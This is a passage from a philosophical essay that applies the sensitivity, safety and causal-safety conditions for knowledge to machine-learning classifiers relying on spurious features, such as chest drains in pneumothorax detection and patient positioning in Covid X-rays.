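A chest drain is a tube that lets out the air trapped around a collapsed lung, a condition called pneumothorax. A classifier that detects pneumothorax by detecting drains relies on a spurious feature, because a lung can be collapsed before anyone treats it. But when a patient has a drain, the classifier's output is sensitive, because if the lung had never collapsed, there would have been no drain and the classifier would have output "no pneumothorax".

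The Covid classifiers also relied on a spurious feature, the space above the patient's shoulders. But if one of the Covid patients had been healthy, the same staff would probably have positioned that patient the same way. A classifier that used only this feature would still have output "Covid-19", so its output is insensitive. The two cases differ because a collapsed lung leads doctors to insert a drain, whereas shoulder position mostly depends on where the X-ray was taken.

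### What to hold fixed

Both verdicts assume a rule about what stays the same when we suppose that the label had been different. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, explains the rule with an example. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. So someone could argue that if Jim asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him.

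Lewis calls the second argument *backtracking*, because it goes from a change in the present back to a change in the past. He thinks some conversations make it appropriate, but that we normally keep the quarrel fixed and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride. The normal procedure is to leave everything as it was until shortly before the time in question, make the smallest change needed for the supposition to be true, and let events unfold according to the actual laws of nature.

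For a classifier, this means changing the label, holding fixed everything that came before it, and letting only the label's effects change. We then run the same model on the resulting input. We also suppose that somebody still takes the image, following the if-clause version of sensitivity.

### When the label causes the feature

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found signs that a real classifier relied on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. The classifier was a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without drains. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set for drains and found them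 in 80 percent.

The team measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The team also used a program to group the pneumothorax X-rays by their internal representations in the network, without using information about drains. Of the two groups they compared, the one where the network made few errors had drains in 84 percent of its X-rays, and the one where it made many had drains in 17 percent.

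An AUC of 0.77 is well above guessing, so the network must have used other information too. For simplicity, imagine a model D that outputs "pneumothorax" exactly when the X-ray shows a drain. A patient's lung collapses on Monday, a doctor inserts a drain on Tuesday, and D correctly outputs "pneumothorax" for an X-ray taken on Wednesday. This output is sensitive, because if the lung had not collapsed on Monday, there would have been no drain on Wednesday and D would have output "no pneumothorax".

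It fails adherence, though, because the patient could easily have had the X-ray on Monday evening, after the lung collapsed but before doctors inserted the drain. D would then have output "no pneumothorax". This failure is serious in practice because D detects the condition in patients whose doctors already know about it but misses it in those who most need a diagnosis. As Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

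*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* defends a related condition, which requires a belief to rest on reasons that wouldn't have been present if the belief had been false. The drain is such a reason for believing that the lung collapsed. So on some accounts a belief can count as knowledge even though the method that produced it is nearly useless for diagnosis.

Some philosophers, including Topey in *Saving Sensitivity*, deny that adherence matters to knowledge. But the problem also shows up when we apply sensitivity to D's negative outputs. Suppose D correctly outputs "no pneumothorax" for someone with healthy lungs and no drain. If one of those lungs had just collapsed, the first X-ray would still have shown no drain, and D would have given the same output. D's negative outputs are therefore insensitive, even though its positive outputs can be sensitive.

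Even for the positive output, the answer depends on exactly what we suppose. Strictly, the label on Wednesday's X-ray describes the state of the lung that day. If we suppose only that the lung was no longer collapsed by then, Lewis's procedure holds Monday's collapse and Tuesday's drain fixed. The lung would have re-expanded with the drain still in place, and D would still have output "pneumothorax". D's output is therefore sensitive to whether the lung collapsed in the first place but not to whether the treatment has worked.

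X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax are fairly common. In the data used in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025), 266 of the 2,379 X-rays without a pneumothorax showed a drain. Some of those drains may have been there for another reason, such as removing fluid.

Li and colleagues also tested whether newer models rely on drains. They took eight large pretrained image models, kept them fixed, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each. Among the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, one of these classifiers detected 96.7 percent of the cases with a drain, but none of the eight did better than guessing on the cases without one. Since all these pneumothoraces were small, their size is unlikely to explain the gap. Retraining the whole model helped somewhat, and one retrained model detected 72 percent of the small cases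 without drains.

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in five of six models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. The five scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on X-rays with drains than on those without, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sixth did little better than guessing on chest diseases in general.

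The most recent of these results is less clear. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied one of the same six models and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they also divided the X-rays without a pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain. If they scored each group separately, as they appear to have done, every X-ray in one group had a drain, so detecting drains could not have helped the model there. The small gap would then be only weak evidence that the model doesn't use drains. The drain labels were also unreliable, since three of the five images the team inspected contained a drain despite being labelled "no drain".

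Missing untreated patients can also affect some groups more than others. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a dataset in which the share of patients with drains differed between men and women. A pneumothorax classifier performed significantly better for one sex than the other, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data by drains.

### When the source of the data explains the correlation

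A feature and a label can also be correlated without either causing the other. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe two ways this happens. In *confounding*, a common cause influences both. In *selection*, an example enters the data only if it meets a condition that depends on both. For instance, a collection of film reviews might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will be correlated with quality in the collection.

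Pooling X-rays from different archives can involve both mechanisms. A hospital may have many Covid patients and its own way of positioning people, and whoever assembles the data may take only Covid-positive images from that hospital. In either case, changing one patient's Covid status would not change how the hospital positions its patients.

A small model shows why this matters. Let Y be the label, V the spurious feature and U the source of the image, each of which can be 0 or 1. The classifier outputs V. Compare two ways in which the data could arise:

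- The label causes the feature: V = Y.
- The source determines both: Y = U and V = U.

In both cases V equals Y in every example, so the classifier is 100 percent accurate, and no number of further examples of Y and V could show which case we are in. Suppose Y had been 0 in an example where Y and V are actually both 1. If the label causes the feature, V becomes 0 and the output changes to 0, so the original output was sensitive. If the source determines both, we keep U at 1, so V stays at 1 and the classifier still outputs 1 when the correct label is 0, which means the original output was insensitive.

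Backtracking reverses the second verdict. Since Y always equals U, we could say that if Y had been 0, U would have to have been 0 too, so V would have been 0 and the output would have changed. Someone might similarly defend the Covid classifier by saying that if this patient had been healthy, the X-ray would have to have come from the archive of healthy patients. This sounds natural when every healthy patient's X-ray in the collection comes from that archive.

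But this defence assumes that the correlation would have held in the situation we use to test whether the output depends on it. If we always allowed backtracking, any shortcut with a strong enough correlation would count as sensitive, and the condition would add little to a test score. It would also misrepresent how a hospital uses the classifier. The hospital's machines and staff stay the same whether or not the next patient has Covid-19, so the doctor needs to know what the classifier would output with those things fixed.

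A feature can belong partly to both categories. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed, so Covid-19 can affect how a patient is positioned. To the extent that it does, position resembles the chest drain, and an output based on it could be sensitive for severe cases but not for mild ones.

### The gull on the water again

Whether model A's output "gull" is sensitive depends on how the photograph came about. Suppose a photographer sits beside a pond and photographs each bird that lands on the water. Model A, which uses only the background, correctly outputs "gull" for one of the photographs. If the bird in it had been a warbler, the background would still have been water and A would still have output "gull", so the output is insensitive.

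Suppose instead that a researcher catches birds in a net near the pond, releases them one at a time, and photographs each bird where it first lands. A gull flies to the water, and A outputs "gull". If the bird had been a warbler, it would most likely have flown to the trees, and A would have output "warbler". The output is sensitive because the kind of bird affects the background, just as a collapsed lung leads to a drain.

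That output can still be unsafe. In the closest situation where the bird is a warbler, it flies to the trees and A does not output "gull", which is all that sensitivity requires. But a warbler could also easily have landed on a stone in the pond, and A would then have output "gull".

Sensitivity and safety also treat the past differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we keep history fixed when we evaluate a counterfactual, but a situation with a different history can still count as close for safety. To judge safety, we therefore don't need to decide whether the bird or the place came first. A's output is unsafe in both stories if a warbler could easily have been on the water.

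### Counterfactual invariance

Developers often look for shortcuts by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the output stays the same. For example, they might replace "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a review and check that a model still classifies it as positive. Veitch and colleagues define the property that such tests look for. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had been left alone. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

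f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except perhaps in cases with a total probability of zero.

Sensitivity requires the output to change when the label changes, whereas invariance requires it to stay the same when Z changes. A model can have either property without the other. The table shows how three classifiers would respond to changes to an X-ray of a collapsed lung with a drain, which all three correctly label "pneumothorax":

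| Classifier | Output if the lung had never collapsed | Output if only the drain were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the drain | "No pneumothorax" | "No pneumothorax" |
| Uses only the lung | "No pneumothorax" | "Pneumothorax" |
| Always outputs "pneumothorax" | "Pneumothorax" | "Pneumothorax" |

The first classifier's output is sensitive, but it isn't invariant to the drain. The second classifier's output has both properties. The third classifier ignores its input, so its output is invariant to the drain but not sensitive. Veitch and colleagues don't treat invariance as sufficient for a good model either. They look for the invariant model with the lowest expected loss, which normally rules out a model that ignores its input.

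We cannot check invariance directly from ordinary data, because we see each example with only one value of Z. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive statistical patterns that an invariant model must show. If the label causes the input, as when a film's star rating influences the text of its review (one of their examples), the model's output must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. If the input causes the label, as when the text of a product review determines how many readers mark it as helpful, and there is confounding but no selection, the output must be independent of Z across all examples. So the correct check, like the sensitivity verdict, depends on the causal structure. These patterns are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, and a model that always gives the same output shows all of them.

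### A model that always outputs "healthy"

The program based on Vandenburgh's example outputs "healthy" for every patient. Only 2 percent of patients have the disease, so the program is correct for about 980 out of 1,000.

None of those 980 correct outputs is sensitive, because the program would have output "healthy" even if the patient had been ill. But all 980 satisfy adherence, because the program labels every healthy person "healthy". For this output, the familiar rate closest to Nozick's sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the program does not label "healthy", which is zero.

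It is less obvious whether the outputs are safe, because that depends on how easily each patient could have been ill. With the 1 percent threshold used for the gulls, a 2 percent chance of disease makes the outputs unsafe. If only one patient in 100,000 had the disease, the outputs would be safe under the same threshold, even though the program would still use no information about any patient.

Topey gives this kind of case as a reason to prefer sensitivity. A belief that is true and held in all nearby worlds is automatically safe, whether or not it responds to the facts. For example, if a patient could not easily have had a certain inherited disease, the program's output "healthy" is safe, but only because of facts about the patient that have no influence on the program. Sensitivity explains what the output lacks, and philosophers have used it similarly to explain why courts distrust purely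 statistical evidence.

### Objections to sensitivity

The always-"healthy" program can satisfy the then-clause version. Suppose a clinic sends every patient with symptoms straight to a specialist and runs the program only on the rest. If one of these healthy patients had been ill, the clinic would not have run the program on them, so the doctor's belief counts as sensitive under this version. Under the if-clause version, it correctly counts as insensitive.

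However, the if-clause version also excludes beliefs that look like knowledge, such as Ernie's belief about the rubbish chute. The same can happen with a good classifier. Suppose an excellent classifier, which relies only on the lungs, correctly outputs "no pneumothorax" at noon. At ten past twelve, the doctor believes on the basis of that output that the patient still has no pneumothorax. If a lung had collapsed since noon, the doctor would still have believed this. The belief is therefore insensitive, but most people would say that the doctor knows.

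Zhao concludes that neither version handles every case. A philosopher could use the if-clause version for some examples and the then-clause version for others, but Zhao thinks this would make the theory's successes ad hoc.

Defenders of sensitivity have several replies to the problem of inductive knowledge. Zhao reports that Cross, Neil and Wallbridge all question which situation is closest in Ernie's case. The chute is so reliable that a blockage would be a larger departure from reality than Ernie not dropping the bag, perhaps because the chute was closed for maintenance. He then wouldn't believe the bag was in the basement, so his actual belief is sensitive. Zhao answers that this doesn't help the if-clause version, because seeing the bag go down the chute is part of Ernie's method.

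The reply also creates a problem when we apply it to classifiers. In the reply, we suppose that the bag is not in the basement now and then change whether Ernie dropped it earlier, which looks like backtracking. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why we shouldn't also say that, if the patient had been healthy, the X-ray would have come from the other archive. Otherwise, the reply that lets us say Ernie knows also makes the Covid classifier's output sensitive.

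Becker and Roush reply instead that Ernie doesn't know that the bag is in the basement, only that it very probably is. Zhao finds this implausible, since people ordinarily take themselves to know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will. The reply also makes it harder to criticise the always-"healthy" program. A doctor who knows that 98 percent of patients are healthy can know that the next one very probably is, with or without the program. If a good classifier can give us only this kind of knowledge too, it differs from the program only in how high the probability is.

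Black and Murphy offer a third reply, which weakens the condition by allowing an insensitive belief to be knowledge if something else the person knows implies it. This covers some deductions, but Zhao points out that it doesn't cover Ernie's belief, because the chute's good record doesn't imply that this bag arrived. The doctor's belief at ten past twelve isn't covered either, since a clear X-ray at noon doesn't imply that the lungs are still fine.

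Topey thinks these repairs start from the wrong place, because sensitivity is only an imperfect sign of what matters, which is whether the belief responds to the facts that make it true. For example, your belief that you are not mistaken in thinking you have hands is insensitive, because if you were mistaken, you would still believe that you weren't. But your reason for this belief is that you have hands, and your belief that you have hands does respond to the facts. The insensitive belief can be connected to the facts through that one.

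Topey's approach suggests a way to distinguish the doctor's insensitive belief from one based on the always-"healthy" program. The doctor's belief is based on an output that responded to the patient's lungs at noon, and on the fact that lungs seldom collapse within ten minutes. The program gives the same output for every patient, so a belief based on it has no such connection to this patient's lungs.

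## Is this the luck of a stopped clock, a fake barn or a lottery ticket?

Russell's observer used a good method, looking at a clock, but the clock had stopped and happened to show the right time. A medical classifier can be right in the same way. Suppose a classifier detects Covid-19 from the lungs and is hardly ever wrong, but a clerk mixes up two files and gives it another patient's X-ray. Both patients have Covid-19, so the output is correct for the doctor's patient, but only by coincidence.

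The classifiers that relied on the space above the shoulders were lucky in a different way. Nobody mixed up any files, and the classifiers treated every X-ray the same way. Vandenburgh draws the same contrast between the broken clock, which is bad luck in the observer's surroundings, and a classifier that uses the wrong feature, which depends on luck even when everything around it is working. Two other famous examples of lucky belief may therefore be better models.

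### Fake barns

In 1976 Alvin Goldman described a driver in a region full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. The driver happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. The driver's eyesight is fine and the barn itself caused the belief, but many philosophers deny that the driver knows this, because a glance at most of the other "barns" nearby would have led to a false belief. Vandenburgh, however, cites experimental evidence that many people think the driver does know.

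A method can be extremely reliable overall and still have this problem. Pardo (2018), in *Safety vs. Sensitivity*, quotes David Manley's example of someone so good at recognising larks that only five other birds in the world would fool them. Manley thinks the person's knowledge is undermined if all five happen to be in their yard along with a real lark.

The Covid detector that labels SARS as Covid is Vandenburgh's machine-learning version. Suppose it outputs "Covid-19" for every patient with either disease and is always right about healthy people. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

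| | Hospital with little SARS | Hospital with much SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with Covid-19 | 499 | 400 |
| Patients with SARS | 1 | 100 |
| Healthy patients | 500 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 90% |
| Share of "Covid-19" outputs that are wrong | 0.2% | 20% |

With the 1 percent threshold used for the gulls, the detector's correct "Covid-19" outputs are safe in the first hospital and unsafe in the second. The detector is the same in both and may be responding to the same marks on the lungs. The problem is that it doesn't suit the second hospital's patients, so that hospital could solve it by adding a separate test for SARS. Vandenburgh suggests that generative AI could put people in a similar position. If enough photographs on a social network are fake, someone who looks at a genuine one can no longer know it is genuine without further evidence.

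Saul Kripke's version of the barn story raises a difficulty for safety. All the façades are red, but some of the real barns are blue, and the driver looks at a blue one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the belief "that is a blue barn" is safe on the strong standard, because there are no blue façades. The belief "that is a barn" is unsafe, because the driver could easily have believed it of a red façade. So the driver would know that the building is a blue barn without knowing that it is a barn.

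A detector with finer labels could produce the same result. Suppose it outputs either "early Covid-19" or "late Covid-19", and only ever labels SARS as "late Covid-19". When a doctor sees a correct "early" output, the belief that the patient has early Covid-19 is safe. The belief that the patient has Covid-19 should be safe too, and it is if we consider only situations in which the model outputs "early". It is unsafe only if we also count the "late" outputs, on which the doctor didn't rely.

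A classifier that relies on a shortcut can be in the same position as the driver. Once half the warblers had moved to the water, photographs of them could fool model A as the façades could fool the driver. But a real barn caused the driver's belief, and the disease caused the SARS detector's correct output. The output of a classifier that uses only shoulder position has no such connection with the patient's lungs, even in a hospital where it is always right.

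### Buses and lottery tickets

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) begins with two versions of a case in which a bus causes harm. In one, an eyewitness identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company, and about 70 percent of such identifications are right. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. The probability that the company's bus was involved is the same in both versions, but courts will readily base a finding on the witness and typically refuse to base one on market share alone.

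Lotteries raise the same puzzle outside the law. Before hearing the result, someone whose ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning doesn't know that it has lost. Now suppose the chance was one in a thousand, but the holder has checked the winning numbers in a newspaper. Most people would say that this person does know, even if the possibility of a misprint leaves a one-in-a-million chance that the ticket won.

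Enoch and colleagues use sensitivity to explain both pairs of cases. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, and the holder would not have believed that it lost. The odds of the lottery would have been the same. If a red bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have called it blue, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70 percent of the buses. Their version of sensitivity requires only that the person would *most probably* not have held the belief if it were false, so it allows for an occasional misprint.

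They also describe a difference, taken from the philosopher Martin Smith, in how people react to mistakes. If the witness turns out to be wrong, the mistake needs an explanation, perhaps that it was dark or that she was lying. If the market share points to the wrong company, there is nothing to explain, because everybody knew it would be wrong about 30 percent of the time. Likewise, if the program that outputs "healthy" for every patient misses a case, an engineer has nothing to investigate.

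Enoch and colleagues reject the argument that courts should insist on sensitive evidence because verdicts ought to be knowledge. They ask which of two criminal justice systems you would choose for your children to live under, one that convicts only on evidence that meets a high epistemic standard or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, and that whatever legal value knowledge has should never outweigh accuracy.

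Their reason for distrusting statistical evidence in court concerns incentives instead. If only ten of the 1,000 people at a stadium event bought tickets, and a court would convict anyone who attended on that basis alone, buying a ticket doesn't protect you from conviction. The law can only encourage people to behave well if its verdicts are sensitive, meaning that they respond to what people do. An automated decision based on a spurious feature could have the same drawback. If a lender's classifier judged applicants only by their neighbourhood, paying off their debts wouldn't help them get a loan.

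Pardo argues that safety matters more than sensitivity for legal evidence. He says sensitivity has little effect on the value of evidence and fails to explain legal doctrine, while safety helps to explain which evidence courts admit, how much weight it has and what standard of proof applies. The book chapter *Safety* discusses an earlier case of his that resembles the fake barns. A jury correctly concludes that a car on a video is the defendant's cab, but it would have reached the same conclusion about any of hundreds of identical-looking cars. Pardo objects to the verdict mainly because the jury would have been wrong in many similar situations.

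In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, Enoch and Spectre take Pardo's main objection to their theory to be that some statistical evidence is sensitive, so statistical evidence can't be equated with insensitive evidence. They reply that he counts any evidence containing a statistic as statistical, whereas the puzzle concerns only bare proportions such as a market share. They also say that they offered sensitivity only as an explanation of the central cases, so a single counterexample can't refute it, any more than one healthy smoker refutes the claim that smoking causes cancer.

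In the bus case, sensitivity gives a more stable verdict than safety. Suppose no other company ran buses near the crash. Then, as Vandenburgh points out, another company could not easily have been responsible, and a court that relied on the citywide market share would have a safe belief, even though its evidence would be no better than before. The belief would still be insensitive, because the citywide share would have been the same whoever caused the crash.

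### Luck that is part of the method

Vandenburgh thinks that some classifiers resemble the Blue Bus case more than the stopped clock, because their dependence on luck is part of the process that forms the belief. In the Blue Bus case, a judge who relies on market share uses a method that would connect the verdict with the facts only by chance, even without a freak event.

He gives two more reasons for the comparison. First, the base rates in a field can guarantee a high score for a program that detects nothing, as when only 2 percent of patients have a disease. Second, developers usually train models to maximise accuracy, which rewards any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not it has the right causal connection. He adds that this training may sometimes produce a model that uses the right features anyway.

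The comparison needs adjusting for a shortcut, because model A's output depends on the photograph, whereas the market share is the same whichever bus caused the crash. A closer parallel would be a witness who didn't see the bus but did see which street it was on, where the Blue Bus Company runs 95 percent of the buses. The witness has excellent evidence about the street but only a statistical link from the street to the company, just as model A detects water well but has only a statistical link from water to gull.

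Some shortcuts don't fit this pattern. Doctors insert a chest drain because a lung has collapsed, so the drain is causally connected to the collapse, just as an eyewitness's report is causally connected to the bus the witness saw. Model D's correct outputs for patients with drains can therefore rest on more than statistical evidence.

### When the correlation cannot easily break

If a shortcut is like a market share, the safety condition can fail to detect what is wrong with it, for the same reason that it failed to detect the weakness of the evidence when only Blue buses ran near the crash. In the best-known example, someone reads the correct temperature from a broken thermometer because a hidden helper always keeps the room at whatever temperature the thermometer shows. Vandenburgh credits this version to Pritchard, who published it in 2012. The belief could not easily have been false,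 so it is safe, but few people would say that anyone can learn the temperature from a broken thermometer.

Hiller and Neta's *Safety and epistemic luck* (2007) had already argued that the safety condition doesn't properly express the idea that knowledge excludes luck. In their version of the thermometer story, which Vandenburgh also describes, the thermometer measures a volatile substance that would explode at any other temperature, and there is no helper.

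They apply the same idea to Gettier's Smith, who wrongly thinks that Jones owns a Ford. This time Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Smith knows nothing about Brown, who has no musical talent. The belief is true in every nearby world, because Brown couldn't easily win a Grammy, but given Smith's evidence it is true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Pritchard's definition of veritic luck is mistaken, because it implies that this belief isn't lucky.

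A helper can also make a classifier's output safe. Suppose a warden keeps every warbler away from the pond where someone is photographing birds. Model A still uses only the water, but its output "gull" is now safe, because a warbler could not easily have been there. The output is still insensitive, because A would have labelled a warbler "gull" if one had got past the warden. Enoch and Spectre describe a similar case in which red lighting would make a table of any colour look red, but an obscure law forbids non-red tables under red lights. The belief that the table is red is then safe but insensitive, and they think it may still fall short of knowledge.

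Wolfgang Schwarz argues in his blog post *Epistemic luck* that such cases reveal a mistake in the whole approach. He imagines a nineteenth-century astronomer who uses Newton's laws to work out whether two asteroids will collide. The astronomer correctly answers "no", but the predicted paths are wrong, and the real reason the asteroids miss each other involves general relativity. The answer is arguably true in all nearby worlds, but the astronomer is still lucky.

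On Schwarz's account, the luck lies in the relation between the evidence and a false assumption. The astronomer assumes that Newton's laws apply. Given that they don't, the evidence no longer supports the answer, so the answer had a high probability of being wrong. This kind of luck doesn't require an error to be objectively close.

This account fits the Covid classifier well. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have Covid-19, and that the staff position every patient in the way that makes the classifier output "Covid-19". A doctor who assumes that the classifier examines lungs might treat its output as near proof. Given that the assumption is false, the output leaves the probability of Covid-19 at 50 percent, so a correct diagnosis is lucky. On Schwarz's account, there is little luck in model A being right in the collection with the 99.9 percent correlation, because even if you know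 that A uses only the background, its output "gull" still makes it 99.9 percent probable that the bird is a gull.

### Causal safety

The causal criterion that Vandenburgh proposes, *causal safety*, is meant to deal with cases like the thermometer. He introduces it with someone who sees what looks like a sheep in a field. Let S be 1 if there is a sheep and 0 if there isn't, and let A be 1 if there appears to be a sheep. The two are connected by this equation:

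A = (S and not U′) or U

U and U′ represent errors. U is 1 if something other than a sheep, such as a woolly rock, looks like a sheep. U′ is 1 if something, such as a wall, hides a real sheep. So there appears to be a sheep if there is one and nothing hides it, or if something else looks like one.

An alternative assigns a value to S, U and U′. An error in an alternative counts if it is *likely*, meaning that its probability given the evidence is above some threshold π, or *actual*, meaning that it has occurred in the case at hand. An alternative is causally relevant if it contains no errors except ones that count. A belief in p based on evidence E is causally safe if p is true in every causally relevant alternative in which E is true.

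The table shows three situations in which someone believes there is a sheep because there appears to be one. Both kinds of error are generally rare in all three.

| Situation | S | U | U′ | Is the belief causally safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sheep in plain view | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A woolly rock and no sheep | 0 | 1 | 0 | No, because the belief is false |
| A woolly rock, with a sheep hidden behind a wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | No, although the belief is true |

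In the first situation, the belief could be false only if something else looked like a sheep. That error is neither likely nor actual, so we can ignore it. In the third situation the same error is actual, because the rock did produce the appearance. The alternative in which there is a rock but no sheep is therefore relevant, even if the surrounding land is so inhospitable that the sheep could never have left the field. The broken thermometer fails for the same reason. Something other than the temperature produced the reading, so other temperatures are relevant however carefully the helper works.

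In the fake barn case, an error is likely but doesn't occur. The driver is looking at a real barn, but most apparent barns in that region are façades, though hardly any are across the whole country. Vandenburgh prefers the local frequency, which makes the belief unsafe, but he says that his theory doesn't require this choice. The same choice affects whether the SARS detector's correct outputs in the second hospital are causally safe. They are unsafe if we calculate the probabilities from that hospital's patients, but they might be safe if we use patients everywhere.

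In the lottery, the number drawn is an independent variable, so the odds alone cannot make the ticket holder's belief causally safe. The newspaper reader's belief can be causally safe because the draw caused the report, and we can ignore the possibility of a misprint if misprints are rare and none occurred this time.

Because the threshold applies to each error separately, a belief can be causally safe and very probably false. Suppose that 50 guests say they will come to a party and each has a 10 percent chance of staying away. If 10 percent is below the threshold and all 50 come, the host's belief that they would all come was causally safe, although its probability was only about half a percent. By the same reasoning, a user who accepts 1,000 correct "gull" outputs could know that all 1,000 birds are gulls, even if the chance of all the outputs being correct was 37 percent. This avoids the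 problem of small risks adding up, but some readers will find these consequences unacceptable.

### Pooled X-rays and birds in their habitats

Vandenburgh says the connection between safety and the search for shortcuts is especially clear for causal safety, but he doesn't work through the equations for a classifier, so the verdicts that follow are inferences from his definition.

Take the simplest version of the Covid classifier, which outputs "Covid-19" exactly when an X-ray shows a lot of space above the shoulders. Let C be 1 if the patient has Covid-19, P be 1 if the staff position patients in a certain way, and M be 1 if the X-ray shows the extra space:

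M = (P and not U′) or U

C doesn't appear in this equation. C and M went together in the training data only because of how the archives were pooled, so for a new patient C can be 0 while M stays at 1, without any error. That alternative is relevant whatever its probability, so the correct output is causally unsafe.

A stronger correlation makes no difference. At the height of an epidemic, 999 of every 1,000 patients X-rayed at a hospital might have Covid-19, and the staff might position all of them the same way. The classifier would be 99.9 percent accurate there, but its outputs would still be no more connected to the patients' lungs than the market share is to the bus.

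Images from the pooled collection itself are an exception. If its compilers accepted only Covid-positive X-rays from the first archive, then no healthy patient's image in the collection shows the extra space unless somebody made a mistake. Someone whose evidence includes the fact that an image comes from this collection could have a causally safe belief, provided that such mistakes are rare and none affected this image. Similarly, a museum visitor can know that a painting is genuine from the room it hangs in if the curators put only genuine paintings there. The knowledge depends on this sorting, so the exception doesn't cover new hospital patients, whose X-rays nobody has sorted.

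Habitat is different, because it can influence both the bird and the background. Let H be 1 if the photographer is at a pond and 0 if they are in a wood. Let G be 1 if the bird is a gull and W be 1 if the background is water:

G = (H and not U₁′) or U₁

W = (H and not U₂′) or U₂

This case has the same structure as Vandenburgh's party, with the habitat in place of the host's plan. Model A outputs "gull" when W is 1. This output can be wrong in two ways, because a warbler may visit the pond (U₁′) or stand in a puddle in the wood (U₂). In the first collection, 5 percent of A's "gull" outputs were for warblers, so at least one of these errors must have a probability of 2.5 percent or more given a water background. That is above a 1 percent threshold, so A's correct "gull" outputs are causally unsafe.

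In the second collection, only 0.1 percent of A's "gull" outputs were for warblers. If both errors are below the threshold, an ordinary correct output passes, even though A never uses the bird. But a correct output in the same collection can fail if the source of a possible error is actually present. Suppose a stray gull lands in a puddle in the wood and A labels it "gull". The puddle, not the pond, produced the watery background, so the possibility of a warbler in the puddle is relevant.

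We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the errors are rare. Perhaps 3 percent of the photographs with water show puddles in woods, and by coincidence nearly all of those puddles had gulls in them. Warblers on water would be as rare as before, but puddles would be common enough to count, and all of A's correct "gull" outputs would be causally unsafe.

Vandenburgh uses a similar point to explain why profiling doesn't give knowledge. Suppose somebody has stolen your phone, only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and men commit 90 percent of phone thefts. You can't know from this that Jake did it. Gender may have some causal influence on theft, but only through personal and social circumstances that often have other causes, such as poverty or family trouble. It is therefore likely that something other than being a man produced these circumstances, and a female thief remains a relevant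 alternative.

The position of patients X-rayed in bed is a comparable feature. Covid-19 can put people in bed, but so can many other conditions. A classifier can therefore give causally unsafe outputs even when its feature is causally connected to the disease.

Causal safety therefore separates two shortcuts that might have the same correlation with the label, but the result depends a good deal on the choices of whoever draws up the causal model. Vandenburgh discusses another hidden helper, who measures the temperature with a different instrument and sets the broken display to match. The belief could be causally safe if the helper is part of the normal causal structure, but it is unsafe if the model represents how thermometers generally work, because the helper is then an abnormality. Similarly, A's output is causally safe if the warden at the pond counts as part of the habitat, but this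 is much less clear if the warden counts as outside interference.

### Luck in training

Users may also be lucky or unlucky in which model they get. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines details such as a model's starting values. Within each set, the models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, such as photographs with added distortions or, for a classifier of eye disease, images from a type of camera not in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave differently elsewhere.

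Suppose a developer trains ten bird classifiers on the first collection, changing only the seed. All ten are 95 percent accurate, but seven work like model A and three like model B. The developer can't distinguish them by their scores, chooses one at random, and happens to get B. (If the shortcut raised the score, as it does for model C, choosing the best score would favour the shortcut every time.)

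The developer's luck in getting B doesn't imply that B's correct outputs are true by luck. The teller was also lucky to see the robber's face, but still knew who the robber was. If the user's method is to accept the output of this fixed model, B's 900 correct outputs on clear photographs are as safe as they would have been if all ten models had worked like B. Getting A would have been bad luck, but A's outputs are unsafe because A uses the background, and they would be just as unsafe if the developer had chosen A on purpose.

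Someone could object that the user's real method is to accept whatever model the training procedure produces. A different seed could easily have produced A, so the user resembles the driver among the façades. The resemblance is limited, because the driver's next building will probably be a façade, whereas a user who has B will still have B for the next photograph. The objection is stronger if the developer retrains the model every night and installs the result without further tests, because each morning's model then has a 70 percent chance of working like A.

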